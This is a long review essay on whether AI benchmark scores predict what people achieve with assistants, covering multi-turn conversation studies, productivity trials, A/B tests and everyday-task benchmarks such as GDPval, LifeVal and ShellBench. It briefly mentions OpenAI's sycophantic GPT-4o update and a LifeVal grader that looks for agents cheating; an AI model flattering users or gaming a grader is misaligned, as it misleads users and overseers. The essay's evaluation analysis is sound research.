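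With a short instruction to ask about urgent matters first, the 9 cases fell to 0, so the models were able to ask questions but often didn't by default. But the instruction didn't ensure that they asked the right questions. Only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines in its first reply.

Hua and colleagues wrote the cases to bring out this problem and ran each one only once per model and condition, so the counts don't estimate how often it happens to real patients. They also note that early advice isn't always unsafe. The danger is that someone who feels ill might read the first paragraph about food poisoning, close the chat and go to bed.

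A smaller problem is that users sometimes reject or overlook a correct answer. In 36% of the failed *ChatBench* conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer but the participant chose another. Some participants may have trusted their own reasoning more, and others may not have read carefully.

Trusting the model more would fix these cases but cause errors in others. When *ChatBench* participants first answered on their own, 10% of their correct answers became wrong after they used a chatbot, while 54% of their wrong answers became right. In one of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, participants who read GPT-4's answers and then researched the questions online became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones.

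In another of their experiments, half of the 192 participants read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong but gave them no overall advantage. Advising people to trust a model more, or to trust it less, therefore only helps those who can tell when it is likely to be right.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

Users often supply the missing details later, but models may use them badly. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into small pieces. In one GSM8K problem, a boy called Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long Jay will need, then adds one fact per message.

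A model given the first two numbers but not the melting rate might answer three hours. When the melting rate comes up, it has to recalculate. Eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations, with another language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing the user. On average, scores were 39% lower when the details arrived one at a time. To check whether the rewording had caused this, they also gave the models all the pieces at once as a bulleted list. Scores then stayed at 95% of the original level. These are GPT-4.1's results for four of the six tasks, on scales from 0 to 100:

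| Task | Complete request | Bulleted list | One detail at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Describing a table in words | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarising about 20 documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The models became less consistent more than they became less able. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and defined

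aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

When the details arrived one at a time, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same request were typically about 50 points apart. The models tended to propose full solutions too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own mistakes. This is closely related to not asking questions, since a model that waits for the missing facts avoids building on an early wrong answer.

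The researchers also tried repeating all the details in a final message to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's average from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it reached with complete requests. A user whose conversation has gone wrong may do better to start a new one with all the details in the first message.

Real users might lose more or less than the simulated ones did. Laban and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, because the simulated user always provides every necessary fact eventually. They also admit that revealing only one fact per message is unusually unhelpful, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had trouble even when an instruction came in just two parts. Simulated users can also be too competent. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4o playing a *ChatBench* participant made too few human mistakes and greatly overestimated people's accuracy.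 Training it on real conversations made it more realistic.

### Results with newer models

Work from 2026 shows that models still do worse in conversation, but it doesn't clearly show whether the gap has narrowed. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 for the first answer to 59.0 for the second, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. *TurnWise* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Chat also did worse over several turns than in its own single-turn answers.

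In *ToolTurns* (2026), a November test of models that use tools, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on the second follow-up. This relative drop of about 8% is much smaller than the 39% average that Laban and colleagues reported in 2025. But each follow-up in *ToolTurns* is a new task, while Laban and colleagues spread one task over several messages. They warn that separate follow-up tasks make models look better at conversation. The *ToolTurns* figure may also overstate the loss, because the judge didn't see the evidence a model had gathered for earlier requests.

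Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models do worse in multi-turn conversations because they misjudge what the user wants, even though they have the necessary ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, provide some support for this. They trained small models to answer as well when details arrived gradually as when they arrived together, using only each model's own single-turn behaviour as a guide. The models reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance.

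Rewording can matter more than it did in the 2025 experiment. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that search documents before answering. For some of them, much of the loss appeared when the researchers rephrased the question as conversational clues, even when all the clues came in one message.

Practical guidance remains difficult for the newest models. In *InteractiveWorld*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had models guide a simulated person through 120 household and workplace tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 41.7% of tasks, including 85% of those that involved a decision, such as choosing the cheaper supplier, but only 20% of those that needed step-by-step guidance, such as clearing up a laboratory. The simulated person completed every task with a perfect assistant and none without help, so the failures come from the models' guidance.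 A real person would often manage part of the task alone.

Two 2026 experiments compared how people did with models of different strength. In one of them, *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people answered questions using models that search documents. A model with 70 billion parameters was more accurate on its own than one with 8 billion, but people did about equally well with either. They still considered the smaller model less reliable.

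*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title. In that study, 14 teams of three people in Berkeley made forecasts with one of four models. With about ten people per model, the study was too small to rule out a useful difference between them.

None of these studies repeats *ChatBench* or the 1,298-person medical study with the same tasks and newer models. Doing so would be the best way to tell whether people now make fuller use of a model's abilities.

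### Lower scores with similar rankings

A benchmark can overstate models' performance and still rank them in roughly the right order, as in *RealSWE*. In *ChatBench*, people who could use the chatbot from the start did better with GPT-4o than with Llama in all five subjects. In *ThReadMed-QA*, GPT-5 stayed ahead of GPT-4o, though its lead shrank from 17.0 points on the first answer to 8.8 on the third.

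Laban and colleagues scored 15 models on complete requests and on requests given in pieces. Averaged over the five tasks that every model completed, the two sets of scores put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the same order (Kendall's τ = 0.77). The same four models took the top four places both times. The middle of the ranking changed more, with Cohere's Command A rising from ninth to fifth, but the models in fifth to tenth place were only about two points apart when requests came in pieces.

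Those rankings involve simulated users, and the experiments with real people tested few models under artificial conditions. The *ChatBench* participants answered questions that someone else had chosen, for 10 cents each. People with a real medical problem have more reason to read carefully and know more about their own history, but they may also be frightened or in pain. It isn't obvious which group would benefit more from an assistant.

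*ChatBench* also compared two models that were 25 points apart. Its published standard errors imply a margin of error of about 6 points on the difference between people using GPT-4o and people using Llama, averaged over the five subjects. The experiment could detect the 9-point difference, but one of the same size would usually miss the difference between two leading models, which may be only a point or two. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as much data, so an experiment that could distinguish such models would need many thousands of participants.

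## Trials that measure work done and decisions made

A few researchers have measured professionals' decisions, the paid work people finish, or changes in people's lives, rather than just quiz answers. The earliest of these trials tested computer-written text long before chat assistants existed.

### Letters to smokers

STOP was a program that wrote personal letters to help people stop smoking. *Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters* (Lennox, Osman and colleagues, 2001) reports a trial of STOP with 2,553 smokers from six general practices in Aberdeen. Each smoker filled in a questionnaire about their habits, their reasons for smoking and what made it hard to stop. The researchers divided them at random into three groups. One group received a letter that STOP had tailored to their answers. Another received a standard letter, essentially what STOP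 produced from a blank questionnaire. The third received only a thank-you note.

After six months, the researchers asked participants whether they had stopped and tested the saliva of those who said yes. The tests confirmed that 3.5% of the tailored group had stopped, compared with 4.4% of the standard group and 2.6% of the group without a letter. Tailoring therefore had no visible benefit over the standard letter. A rough 95% interval for its effect runs from 2.7 percentage points worse to 1.0 point better, so a small benefit is still possible.

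The smokers did pay more attention to the tailored letters. About 64% remembered receiving one and 29% kept it, compared with 46% and 19% for the standard letter. Someone who judged the letters by these figures would have picked the tailored version.

The trial couldn't show why tailoring failed. Reiter, Robertson and colleagues suggest one possible reason in *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System*. Every standard letter contained practical tips, such as picking a day to stop smoking. STOP included such tips in only about a third of its letters, because a well-established theory held that many smokers weren't ready for them. The most common complaint about the content of the tailored letters was that they gave too little practical advice.

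The STOP trial took 20 months and cost about £75,000. It needed many participants because very few smokers stop, whatever letter they receive. Its negative result was published, but AI papers rarely present such results, according to *Lessons from a failure*, a later paper on the trial. If other failed trials stay unpublished, published trials will make language technology look more useful than it is.

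### Decisions in intensive care

BT-45 was a program that summarised about 45 minutes of medical data on a baby in intensive care, including heart rate, blood oxygen, temperature and treatments. Reiter, Gatt and colleagues, in *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, describe a test with 35 doctors and nurses and 24 recorded cases. Each person saw eight cases as BT-45 summaries, eight as summaries written by medical experts and eight as graphs. They had three minutes per case to choose from 18 possible actions, and their score was

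score = share of the appropriate actions chosen − share of the inappropriate actions chosen

In one case, four actions were appropriate and twelve were inappropriate. A nurse who chose two appropriate actions and one inappropriate one would score 2/4 − 1/12, or about 0.42.

BT-45's summaries were about as helpful as the graphs (average scores of 0.34 and 0.33) but less helpful than the experts' summaries (0.39). However, staff couldn't routinely write summaries like the experts', since some of those in an earlier experiment had taken several hours to write.

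Decisions made with BT-45's summaries were no better, relative to those made with the experts' summaries, when the two summaries mentioned more of the same events. It mattered more whether a summary included the facts needed for the particular decision. When the right action was to adjust the monitoring equipment, people scored 0.59 with the experts' summaries and 0.22 with BT-45's. The program had recognised strange readings as sensor errors but tended to leave them out as medically unimportant.

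A metric that counts shared words treats a missing mention of a faulty sensor like any other missing words. In *Textual Properties and Task Based Evaluation*, Gatt and Portet therefore designed metrics that used medical knowledge, for instance to check whether the events in a summary were relevant to the appropriate actions. They report that knowledge-based metrics tracked some measures of decision quality, while surface metrics such as ROUGE did not.

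Studies like these are still uncommon. *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a review of research on computer-written text, cites a 2025 paper in which Ehud Reiter discusses how rarely language-technology researchers evaluate real-world impact. The review defines impact as the change in an important outcome when people use a system in practice. BT-45's test wouldn't fully qualify, because the doctors and nurses made decisions about recorded cases rather than babies in their care. *NLG Evaluation* hopes that impact studies will be much more common by 2036, but expects most researchers to keep using simpler and cheaper methods.

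### Comparing AI with no AI, and one model with another

The smoking trial compared the standard letter with no letter, and the letter probably helped. It also compared the tailored letter, which was more sophisticated, with the standard one, and there was no sign that the tailored letter helped more.

A trial that compares people using a chat assistant with people working alone can show that the assistant helps. But to show that a better model helps more, researchers have to give different people different models.

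Suppose a report takes an hour to write without AI and 45 minutes with either an old model or a new one that has much higher benchmark scores. A trial comparing the new model with no AI would find a 25% time saving. The new model's developer might credit the higher scores, even though the old model would save just as much time.

Comparing the results of separate trials doesn't solve this. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) cites two studies. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer-support workers became 14% more productive with a system based on an early GPT model. Noy and Zhang found a gain of about 40% on professional writing tasks with ChatGPT, which used a larger model. The larger model may explain some of the difference, but so may the type of work.

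### Translators with thirteen models

In a 2024 experiment, Merali gave 300 professional translators different models for the same tasks. They translated short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. The texts included a passage from a novel, a political question about a bad harvest and summaries of economics papers.

Each translator first translated one text alone. For the next five texts, Merali randomly assigned each translator to one of 13 language models or to no AI. Three experienced translators graded each translation on a seven-point scale. Participants earned $10 for the session, plus $2 for every translation with an average grade of at least 6.

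Across all 13 models, people with AI took 414 seconds per text on average, and people without it took 601. Their average grades were 4.71 and 4.51, respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A trial that compared only AI with no AI would have found a clear gain in speed but not in quality.

Merali then compared the models by training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training each one. For every tenfold increase in compute:

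- translators took 12.3% less time
- their grades rose by 0.25 points
- their earnings per minute, including bonuses, rose by 16.1%

Translations therefore did get better with stronger models, which the pooled comparison had hidden by averaging over weak and strong ones.

The size of these effects is less certain. The 12.3% comes from a saving of about 51 seconds, with a 95% interval from roughly 20 to 82 seconds. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation appears to treat 1,392 translations as independent, although each person did five of them and there were only 13 models. A few very slow translators can also strongly affect an average time. When Merali analysed the logarithm of time, which reduces their influence, the saving was about 9%.

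The benefit also depended on the translator's initial speed. Translators who had been slower than the median on the first text saved 21.1% of their time for each tenfold increase in compute, while faster translators saved 4.9%.

A tenfold increase in compute is also large. If the time saved grows linearly with the logarithm of compute, doubling the compute saves about 15 seconds on a seven-minute text. A translator choosing between two similar models would probably not notice the difference, though an agency with thousands of texts might.

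### Consultants, data analysts and managers

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) repeated the experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. In one, a manager had to use two long International Monetary Fund documents to correct a junior analyst's report on whether a textile company should open a factory in Greece. Participants earned $15 per task and another $15 if an expert graded their work at least 5 out of 7.

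AI improved the average grade by about 0.6 points. Merali also reports that it raised basic pay per minute by 81%, but that seems too high because the percentage is calculated from a regression constant, which normally describes only one reference profession and task. Without adjustments for profession and task, basic pay rose from $0.98 to $1.47 per minute, or 50%.

Even this figure can mislead, because the average time per task fell by only 101 seconds, from almost 27 minutes, and that difference could be due to chance. Averaging pay per minute gives a lot of weight to very fast workers. Someone who finishes a $15 task in 5 minutes earns $3 per minute, as much as six people combined who each take half an hour.

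The paper's main claim is that each year of progress in AI models reduced task time by about 8%. Merali estimated this by fitting a line to task times and model release dates, counted in months from November 2022. The same analysis included people without AI, whose release date Merali set to zero.

This mixes up the two comparisons. If every model, old or new, cut a task from 25 minutes to 22, the line would still slope downwards, because the people without AI, who were slower, would all be at the start. They did roughly a third of the tasks, so the 8% doesn't show that newer models saved more time than older ones.

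Merali's analysis of compute avoids this problem by including only people who used AI:

| Effect of ten times more compute | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the analysis of time | 1,392 | 316 |
| Time | 9% less | 6% less (not significant) |
| Grade, out of 7 | +0.25 | −0.03 (not significant) |

The grade in the last column covers only analysis and writing tasks, not those that required other software, such as making slides. The 95% interval for time runs from about 16% less to 6% more. The second experiment therefore doesn't contradict the first, but it provides little evidence of its own that stronger models save time.

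### Better models, but not better work

For the analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had the models do the work alone, and experts graded the results the same way. The models' grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7, compared with 3.52 for people without AI.

People who used a model averaged about 4.3, whether the model was weak or strong. They scored higher than the weakest models did alone (3.3 to 3.7) but lower than the strongest ones. Someone with one of the best models could often have earned the bonus by submitting its answer unchanged.

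The estimate for people using AI is rough, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.33 points to a gain of 0.27 points per tenfold increase in compute. That interval includes a gain as large as the translators', but not one as large as the models made alone.

Merali suggests that people stop improving their work once it reaches a certain standard, and that they lower very good answers towards their own level. Participants may also have left out part of the task when they wrote to the model, as many did in *ChatBench*, while the models working alone presumably received all of it. This might help explain why the translators benefited more clearly. A translator can paste in a paragraph and ask for it in Spanish, but a manager correcting the report on Greece has to get the right facts from two long documents into a text-only chat.

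### Whether compute can stand in for benchmark scores

Merali compared models by compute rather than benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues found that compute is a reasonable substitute for general capability within a family of models. It is less reliable across families, because developers differ in how much capability they get from the same compute. Newer models also tend to be better for reasons other than compute.

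The substitution works less well for individual benchmarks. Since benchmark scores tend to rise together, Merali's experiments can't show which benchmark is the best guide for a translator. They also can't show what happens when a developer raises one score through special training.

But the grades that models earned working alone in the 2025 experiment are a kind of benchmark score. Much as in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, every model did the same tasks, experts marked the answers, and no user was involved. People then did those same tasks with the models' help, so if higher scores always meant better assisted work, the effect should have been easy to see. Yet the quality of people's work did not rise with compute, even though the models' scores did.

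This single experiment provides some of the most direct evidence that a better score may not make an assistant more useful, but it covered only 167 graded pieces of assisted work on short tasks. People may learn to trust and use strong models better after months of practice. Saving time would also be useful even if quality stayed the same, though the experiment was too small to establish that people saved time.

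### Product tests with different models

Companies can compare models without giving ordinary users a special task. In an A/B test, like those OpenAI ran before launching its sycophantic GPT-4o update, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares what they do.

The online marketplace Etsy published a test of translation systems that measured purchases. Russell and Gillespie (2016) explain in *Measuring the behavioral impact of machine translation quality improvements with A/B testing* that a general-purpose system often mistranslated Etsy's products. For example, it translated "clutch" as a car part when the seller meant a purse.

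Russell and Gillespie trained three new systems for English to French on Etsy's own product descriptions. They compared them with the general system, which had a BLEU score of 38.3, and asked bilingual crowdworkers which translations were better:

| System | BLEU | Preferred the new system | Preferred the general system | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.2 | 34% | 29% | 36% |
| 2 | 50.4 | 25% | 31% | 44% |
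| 3 | 46.9 | 36% | 27% | 37% |

System 2 had the highest BLEU score, but the crowdworkers had no clear preference for it over the general system. They clearly preferred only System 3, which had the lowest BLEU score of the three. Russell and Gillespie used professional translations for System 3's final adjustments, including many with words like "clutch". The BLEU test used sellers' own translations, some of which may have been poor.

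They then ran a 66-day A/B test of System 3 against the general system, with 88,106 visitors. The share of visits that led to a purchase was 8.7% higher with System 3 (95% interval 2.6% to 14.8%). Etsy did not disclose the actual purchase rate, but if 20 in every thousand visits led to a purchase with the general system, nearly 22 would with System 3.

All three new systems had much higher BLEU scores than the general one, so in that sense a higher score and a better outcome went together. But if Etsy had tested only the system with the best score, it would have picked one that readers didn't prefer. Systems 1 and 2 might also have raised purchases, but Russell and Gillespie didn't try them on visitors.

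A purchase is also the shop's goal and not necessarily the visitor's. Someone who learns from a better translation that a bag is too small may be right not to buy it. Overall, though, people probably make better shopping decisions when they can tell what an item is.

### When AI slowed people down

Comparing work done with and without AI can't rank models, but it can show that an assistant doesn't help. In early 2025, the AI evaluation organisation METR ran a randomised trial with experienced software developers. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* (2026) reports that they took 19% longer with AI on software they knew well, while believing it had made them faster. So their own ratings would have been wrong even about whether the tools helped.

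The result is dated because coding tools have changed a great deal since early 2025. According to the same article, METR's later estimates weren't reliable enough to show how much developers gain from current tools. The slowdown shouldn't be taken as evidence about the models of late 2026, and it doesn't show whether a different model would have done better at the time.

### From written code to software people use

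The size of a gain also depends on which stage of the work researchers measure. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They studied three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on a task.

The table shows how much developers produced with all three, compared with no AI. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and add them to a project, and a release is a finished version of the software.

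| Measure | Output with AI, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding when a product is ready.

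They describe this with a standard economic formula in which AI output and human effort can replace each other only to a small extent. With their estimate of how replaceable the two are, and equal weights that are invented here for simplicity, a single stage of the work would look like this:

output = [½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

A is the amount of material from the previous stage, and H is the human effort at this one. Both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it to no more than 1.26. To raise output further, developers would need to spend more time on review or have better tools for it.

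A coding benchmark such as SWE-bench covers only one stage of this work, so a large gain in its score could bring a much smaller gain in finished software. Newer tools still increased releases, by about 10% for autocomplete and about another 20% for agents working alongside developers.

Developers in this study chose when to start using AI, so some may have started because they were about to begin a busy project. Demirer and colleagues matched each developer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and the effects of AI rose around major model launches. This makes a real effect more likely, but a randomised trial would be stronger evidence, especially for the exact percentages.

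The researchers also checked whether people used the additional software. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025 in three of four large app marketplaces and had changed little in the fourth. But total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

App use isn't the right measure for everyone. A parent who builds an app to organise lifts to football practice has succeeded if it works for one team, even if nobody else downloads it. The marketplace data also leave out software that companies build for their own staff, where an improvement could save many hours of work.

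## Benchmarks built from everyday requests

Trials with real users can take months or years, and developers now replace their models every few months, so some researchers have tried to improve benchmarks by filling them with the kinds of tasks people bring to assistants. Two well-known examples appeared in 2024, another in 2025, and at least five more in October and November 2026.

These benchmarks resemble ordinary use far more than XSum or GLUE does. But their scores may still predict poorly what users achieve, because a grader can reward things that make no difference to the user and miss things that do.

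### Turning requests into test items

The tasks in *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) are based on 10,456,576 queries that people typed to personal AI assistants and agreed to share. A program grouped queries with similar meanings into clusters. GPT-6.1 Sol read 100 queries from each of the 250 largest clusters and wrote a typical scenario for each of the 233 coherent clusters. Developers turned scenarios into tasks by inventing a user's emails, receipts, calendars and other files. The 100 finished tasks reflect common subjects, but no user typed them. The original queries are private, so outsiders can't check how well the tasks represent them.

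The next step is to write success criteria, and *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets conditions that many different answers could meet. In one task, an agent searches public listings and recommends one to three studio flats. It must calculate every monthly cost correctly, stay within the user's limits, and give rents and dates that the listings support. The criteria also cover needs that a user might not mention, such as advice about cold weather for someone moving from Florida to Minnesota.

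Writing criteria takes a lot of work. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks for work and daily life, has 203 tasks and 4,014 criteria. Building it took more than 4,500 hours of human annotation, or about 22 hours per task.

The last step is grading. In *EverydayBench*, a program checks calculations and file formats, and GPT-5.4 checks whether the web pages an agent cites support its claims. GPT-5.4 then scores each part of the result from 1 to 5. A result passes if its weighted total is at least 85% and no part scores below 3.

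### WildBench and Arena-Hard

WildBench, from 2024, contains 1,024 requests selected from more than a million logged conversations between people and chatbots. A language model grades each answer using a checklist written for that request. Arena-Hard, from the same year, has 500 requests that people typed on Chatbot Arena. It used a language model to find demanding requests, such as ones that needed specialist knowledge. A judge model compares each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, because judges can favour an answer for its position.

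Both benchmarks contain real users' words, but neither is a representative sample, since their creators deliberately left out easy requests.

Both benchmarks had reported correlations of about 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's ratings, and WildBench also matched people's votes closely in *RSI Arena*. These results are good evidence that the benchmarks predict preference. But MixEval-Hard reached 0.96 with questions from older benchmarks, so real requests may not be necessary for predicting votes. The small difference means little because the comparisons used different models. The correlations with votes don't show that either benchmark predicts what people achieve with an assistant.

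### Models as graders

Judge models can favor an answer just because it is longer. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues, who developed AlpacaEval, asked one version of GPT-4 to answer either briefly or in detail. Its win rate was 22.9% with brief answers and 64.3% with detailed ones. After a statistical correction for length, the two rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. WildBench uses a simpler correction, which counts a narrow win as a tie if the winning answer is much longer.

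Specific criteria probably leave less room for this bias. A judge that has to decide which of two travel plans is better may be swayed by headings and length, but they matter less if it only has to decide whether the plan includes a charging stop. Even so, judges make mistakes, and researchers measure how often by having people grade the same answers. They usually report Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

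κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts and p_e is the share expected by chance. In ShellBench, people graded a sample of criteria without seeing the verdicts of the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol. They agreed with the judge on 250 of 278, or 89.9%. Because both passed most criteria, they would have agreed on about 59.6% by chance, so κ is (0.899 − 0.596) ÷ (1 − 0.596), or 0.75.

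*EverydayBench* also measures how well human readers agree with each other. On the 1-to-5 scores, κ was 0.63 between the judge and a person and 0.64 between two people, so the judge was about as reliable as another human reader. But those readers weren't going to rent the flat or take the trip themselves, so they may have missed the same problems as the judge.

Small grading errors add up when one failed criterion fails the whole task, as in ShellBench. If a judge had an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing each satisfied criterion, it would fail a perfect answer to a task with eight criteria about 15% of the time. The 2% is hypothetical, but people overturned 16 of the 80 failing verdicts they checked, compared with 12 of the 198 passing ones.

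A judge may also give higher scores to answers written in its own style. GPT-6.1 Sol judged ShellBench and also came third in it. Koc and colleagues mention combining judges from different developers as an alternative.

### GDPval

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and property management. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on real work products, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same field then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

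In September 2025, the best model on the 220 public tasks was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work matched or beat the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December.

Expert graders can still reward appearance. OpenAI noted that Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 for accuracy. Layout matters in a client presentation, but a manager who depends on the figures might have been better off with GPT-5's version.

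*GDPval* (2025) argues that data on how companies use AI arrive late, so testing models directly can give an earlier indication of economic effects. That is a sensible reason to build such a test, but its results need checking against the later data. In the benchmark, models also work alone from a complete set of instructions. OpenAI estimated that they did the tasks about 100 times faster than experts, but this leaves out the time people would spend checking and revising the work.

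Merali's 2025 experiment comes closest to such a check. It found that more powerful models did better work alone but didn't clearly improve the work of people using them. GDPval could therefore be a good measure of what a model can produce and still overstate how much a better model helps a professional.

### LifeVal

OpenAI announced LifeVal, its benchmark for life outside work, on 2 November 2026. OpenAI chose the tasks by using surveys of how people spend their time and asking 3,995 people where they would most like a personal assistant's help. *LifeVal* (2026), the paper that followed, gives slightly different counts, with over 3,800 consumers and 148 categories of task. OpenAI then recruited people to write tasks based on their own ChatGPT conversations, files and circumstances, and every task had to pass at least three rounds of human checks.

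*今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, describes one of the tasks. A parent wants three candidates for a full-time nanny job who know first aid, don't smoke and charge $25 to $30 an hour. The agent has to read CVs to find them.

Park (2026) extracted the scores from OpenAI's charts for *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, a guide for Korean developers. Each score is an average over 169 tasks with the same reasoning setting.

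| Model | Release | LifeVal score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 49.3% | |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 73.0% | 23.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 77.4% | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 80.0% | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 80.6% | 0.6 |

Some gains don't exactly match the differences between the scores shown because Park calculated them before rounding. Astra's 80.6% is an "average reward", a term the announcement doesn't define. Park warns that it may include partial credit, so Astra may not have completed 80.6% of the tasks.

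Outsiders can't check much of what OpenAI reports about LifeVal. Yang (2026), in *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*, reported the day after the announcement that OpenAI had not released the full set of tasks, the scoring code or margins of error. All the published scores are for OpenAI's own models. OpenAI also used LifeVal over the previous year to decide what to improve, so some of the rise in scores may reflect work aimed at this kind of test.

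OpenAI's announcement, *LifeVal*, describes the benchmark as "measuring how well AI helps people complete everyday tasks". But the scores measure the model's work on the task, and OpenAI seems to have published no evidence that people get more done with a higher-scoring model. *LifeVal* values these kinds of tasks at over $1.7 trillion a year, based on what people said they would pay for a digital "superassistant". That suggests the tasks matter to people, but it doesn't show how much of that value they would get from a model that scores 80%.

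### The small gain from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.6 on LifeVal, but much higher on some other benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Vellum, an AI software company, reproduces OpenAI's results for two coding benchmarks. The last column shows the newer model's gain as a share of the gap between GPT-5.6's score and 100%.

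| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra | Share of remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeVal | 80.0% | 80.6% | 3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 5% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 65.7% | 72.6% | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 37.3% | 57.7% | 33% |

GPT-5.6 came in several versions. The other three results are for the version called Sol, while OpenAI's LifeVal chart doesn't specify one.

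One possible explanation is that LifeVal has a ceiling well below 100%. If some tasks were impossible or some criteria were wrong, scores would level off near that ceiling. The shrinking gains fit this pattern, as do the results at the maximum reasoning setting. GPT-5.6 scored 82.6% there and Astra scored 82.5%, although Astra's attempts cost about twice as much ($20.04 compared with $9.65).

The grading might also hide an improvement. According to ifeng, one grader based on GPT-5.6 checks whether the agent completed the task, and another looks for cheating. They might favour GPT-5.6's answers or miss cases where Astra's advice is better.

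Chance could also account for the result. If the difference between the two models' scores had a standard deviation of 20 points across the 169 tasks, the average difference would have a standard error of 20 ÷ √169, or about 1.5 points, and a margin of error of about 3. Astra could then be more than 3 points better than GPT-5.6, or more than 2 points worse.

Finally, everyday help may really have stopped improving while technical skills advanced. ifeng reports that Astra's main remaining problem on LifeVal was wrong information or advice, which better command-line skills wouldn't necessarily fix. This explanation is plausible, but the scores could have another cause, since Astra barely improved on DeepSWE either. OpenAI could narrow down the possible explanations by publishing results for each task. If both models repeatedly failed the same few criteria, a ceiling would be more likely, and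 people could check whether those criteria were reasonable.

### ShellBench and the software around the model

ShellBench tests a model together with its harness, the software that lets it read files and take actions. By early December 2026, Koc and colleagues had tested 19 models, almost all in five harnesses, in 84,600 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, passing 62.5% of attempts. The table shows pass rates for the five leading models.

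| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.6% | 60.6% | 59.6% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.1% | 63.7% |

For these five models, the median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 9.6 points, while the median gap between the best and worst model in the same harness was 7.9 points. Someone choosing among leading models may therefore gain as much from choosing the right harness as from choosing the right model. Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra by 7.6 points in Claude Code but trailed it by 4.3 in Pi.

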